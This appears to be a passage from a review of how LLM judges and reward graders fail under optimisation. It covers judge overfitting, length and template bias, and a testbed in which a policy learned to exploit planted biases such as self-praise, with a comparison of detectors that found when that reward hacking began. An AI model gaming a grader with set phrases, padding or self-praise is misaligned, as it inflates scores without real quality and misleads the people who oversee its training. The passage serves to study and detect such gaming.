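Researchers can therefore measure and correct a grader's errors, but only with human labels on the optimised texts. For best-of-n selection, readers would compare the drafts the grader selected with random drafts from the same policy. Labels on unselected drafts would miss the grading errors that get a draft selected. The corrected figure also applies only to readers like those who supplied the labels.

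### A judge tuned on ten examples

Human labels can also mislead if a developer uses the same ones to improve a judge and to measure it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tuned a prompted judge's instructions on a small set of software directories that senior engineers had rated from 1 to 5. The tuned judge gave exactly the same rating as the engineers 80% of the time on that set, but it matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 directories.

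The paper gives the size of the tuning set as 15 directories in one place and ten cases in another. If the full set includes the tuning cases, the judge matched only 41% to 45% of the remaining ratings. Overfitting is a likely cause, but chance and a change in labels are also possible. Even without tuning, a judge with a true agreement rate of 50% could match 8 of 10 ratings. The labels changed because engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their ratings rated the rest.

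A developer can avoid the problem by using one set of labels to tune the judge and another to measure it, with enough labels in the second set to give a useful margin of error. Counting failed verdicts also helps. In an earlier version of Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving readable ratings, and the software recorded a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best.

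### What cheaper checks can detect

Several checks need no new reading by people. They are useful for finding false gains early, before anyone pays for a human comparison.

A reference grader from another model family can detect errors specific to the training grader's family. If its score falls while the training score rises, the developer has good reason to stop. If both scores rise, the gain may still be false, as Kovacs and colleagues found with translations. A reference grader trained on different people's labels is a more independent check than one that differs only in its base model.

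A panel of graders averages out only the errors that its members don't share. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Disagreements within a panel can still show which texts people should read first.

Comparing texts of similar length shows whether a gain depends on writing more. It can't detect padding within the same length, and it can hide a real improvement if the extra length is useful. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this for summaries of 20 articles, where people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Correcting a judge for length lowered its success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Also, if a trained policy nearly always writes more than the old one, the few pairs of similar length will be unusual. A developer can instead ask both policies for the same length,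 and should report the results with and without this control.

Tracking a reference score during training can show when it stops rising with the training score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests measuring the gap between the two scores and subtracting the gap that existed before optimisation, provided that both scores are on the same scale. For example, if the training grader's average rises from 70 to 90 and the reference grader's from 60 to 65, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, so 15 points of it arose during training. If a developer keeps the version with the highest reference score, that score probably overstates the version's quality because it was used to choose the version. Confirming the choice requires new prompts and either another grader or readers.

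Audits for repetition and templates cover many texts at once. A short program can count identical opening lines and repeated sentences and compare the counts with those for the old policy and human writers. It would have found the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, but not the reworded passages in LongWriter-Zero. LLM judges have long been weak at detecting rewording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the judges it tested correctly called identical answers a tie, but all could be fooled to some extent by a list padded with repeated points.

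Templates can account for much of a gain. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimiser changed an agent's instructions so that every explanation began with set phrases that the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. One way to detect such a gain is to regrade the texts after a model has rephrased them. In a reasoning experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. This test suits reports better than fiction, since rephrasing a story may destroy some of what makes it good.

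### A testbed with planted biases

Such checks are hard to evaluate in real training because nobody knows all of a grader's errors or when a policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) by building a testbed with a known error. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with rubric scores from Qwen3.5-27B. A second judge, built on the same model, checked for one planted feature and added 0.5 to the reward when it was present. The feature was either a set of favoured words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself.

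The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately to see when the policy began to exploit the bias. They counted exploitation as starting once the bonus made up a large enough share of the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tested each bias on general instructions and on medical questions, in eight runs total. The policy exploited the bias in six of them, starting between steps 68 and 478.

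The policy tended to start exploiting the bias earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. This is a concern because real graders are often biased towards features that do accompany quality, such as length and detail. In the two remaining runs the policy never exploited the bias, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance. A grader can therefore have an exploitable bias even if a training run shows no visible problems.

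The testbed also shows how an outside benchmark can fail to detect the damage. After training on general instructions, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on the model-graded Arena-Hard, while a policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other policy scored 33.3.

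Wang and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could identify from the training logs when exploitation began. They gave the detectors the prompts, answers, rubrics and, in most cases, the total reward, but not the separate bonus. Their own detector was an agent that compared early answers with late ones, flagged a habit that might be growing more common, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. They also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, with four underlying models, and two simpler monitors that checked each training step separately.

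| Detector | Runs detected | Average error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, two versions | 6 of 6 | 20 and 28 steps |
| Claude Code, four versions | 6 of 6 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Monitor of single steps | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |
| Monitor of single steps, with rewards | 3 of 6 | 100 steps |

The difference probably arises because a line of self-praise looks harmless in a single answer, but not when it spreads from a few answers to nearly all of them. Developers can check for such a change with little effort by saving answers throughout training and having a strong model or a person compare early samples with late ones.

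Detection would probably work less well on long texts than these results suggest. Each run had one simple bias, while a real grader has many that overlap. The comparison covered only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure how often false alarms occur. A detector can show that a habit is spreading, but not whether readers dislike it. For example, a policy that begins to write more dialogue might be exploiting the grader or telling better stories.

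### What a paper should report

Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both propose reporting standards, and the evidence above suggests how to adapt them to long texts. What a paper should report depends on how it uses the grader.

- **Scoring a benchmark:** the grader's version and instructions; the number of ties and unreadable verdicts; whether the scores are raw or corrected; and the grader's error rates on each system's own texts, with margins of error and a description of the readers who supplied the labels.
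- **Selecting the best of n drafts:** the value of n; how often readers prefer the selected draft to a random one from the same policy; and the score from a grader that took no part in the selection, for several values of n.
- **Training a policy, or optimising its instructions:** the training and reference scores throughout; the grader's error rates on texts from the start and the end; readers' choices between old and new texts, with and without matched lengths; the rates of repeated openings and passages; the number of runs; and how the researchers chose the final version.
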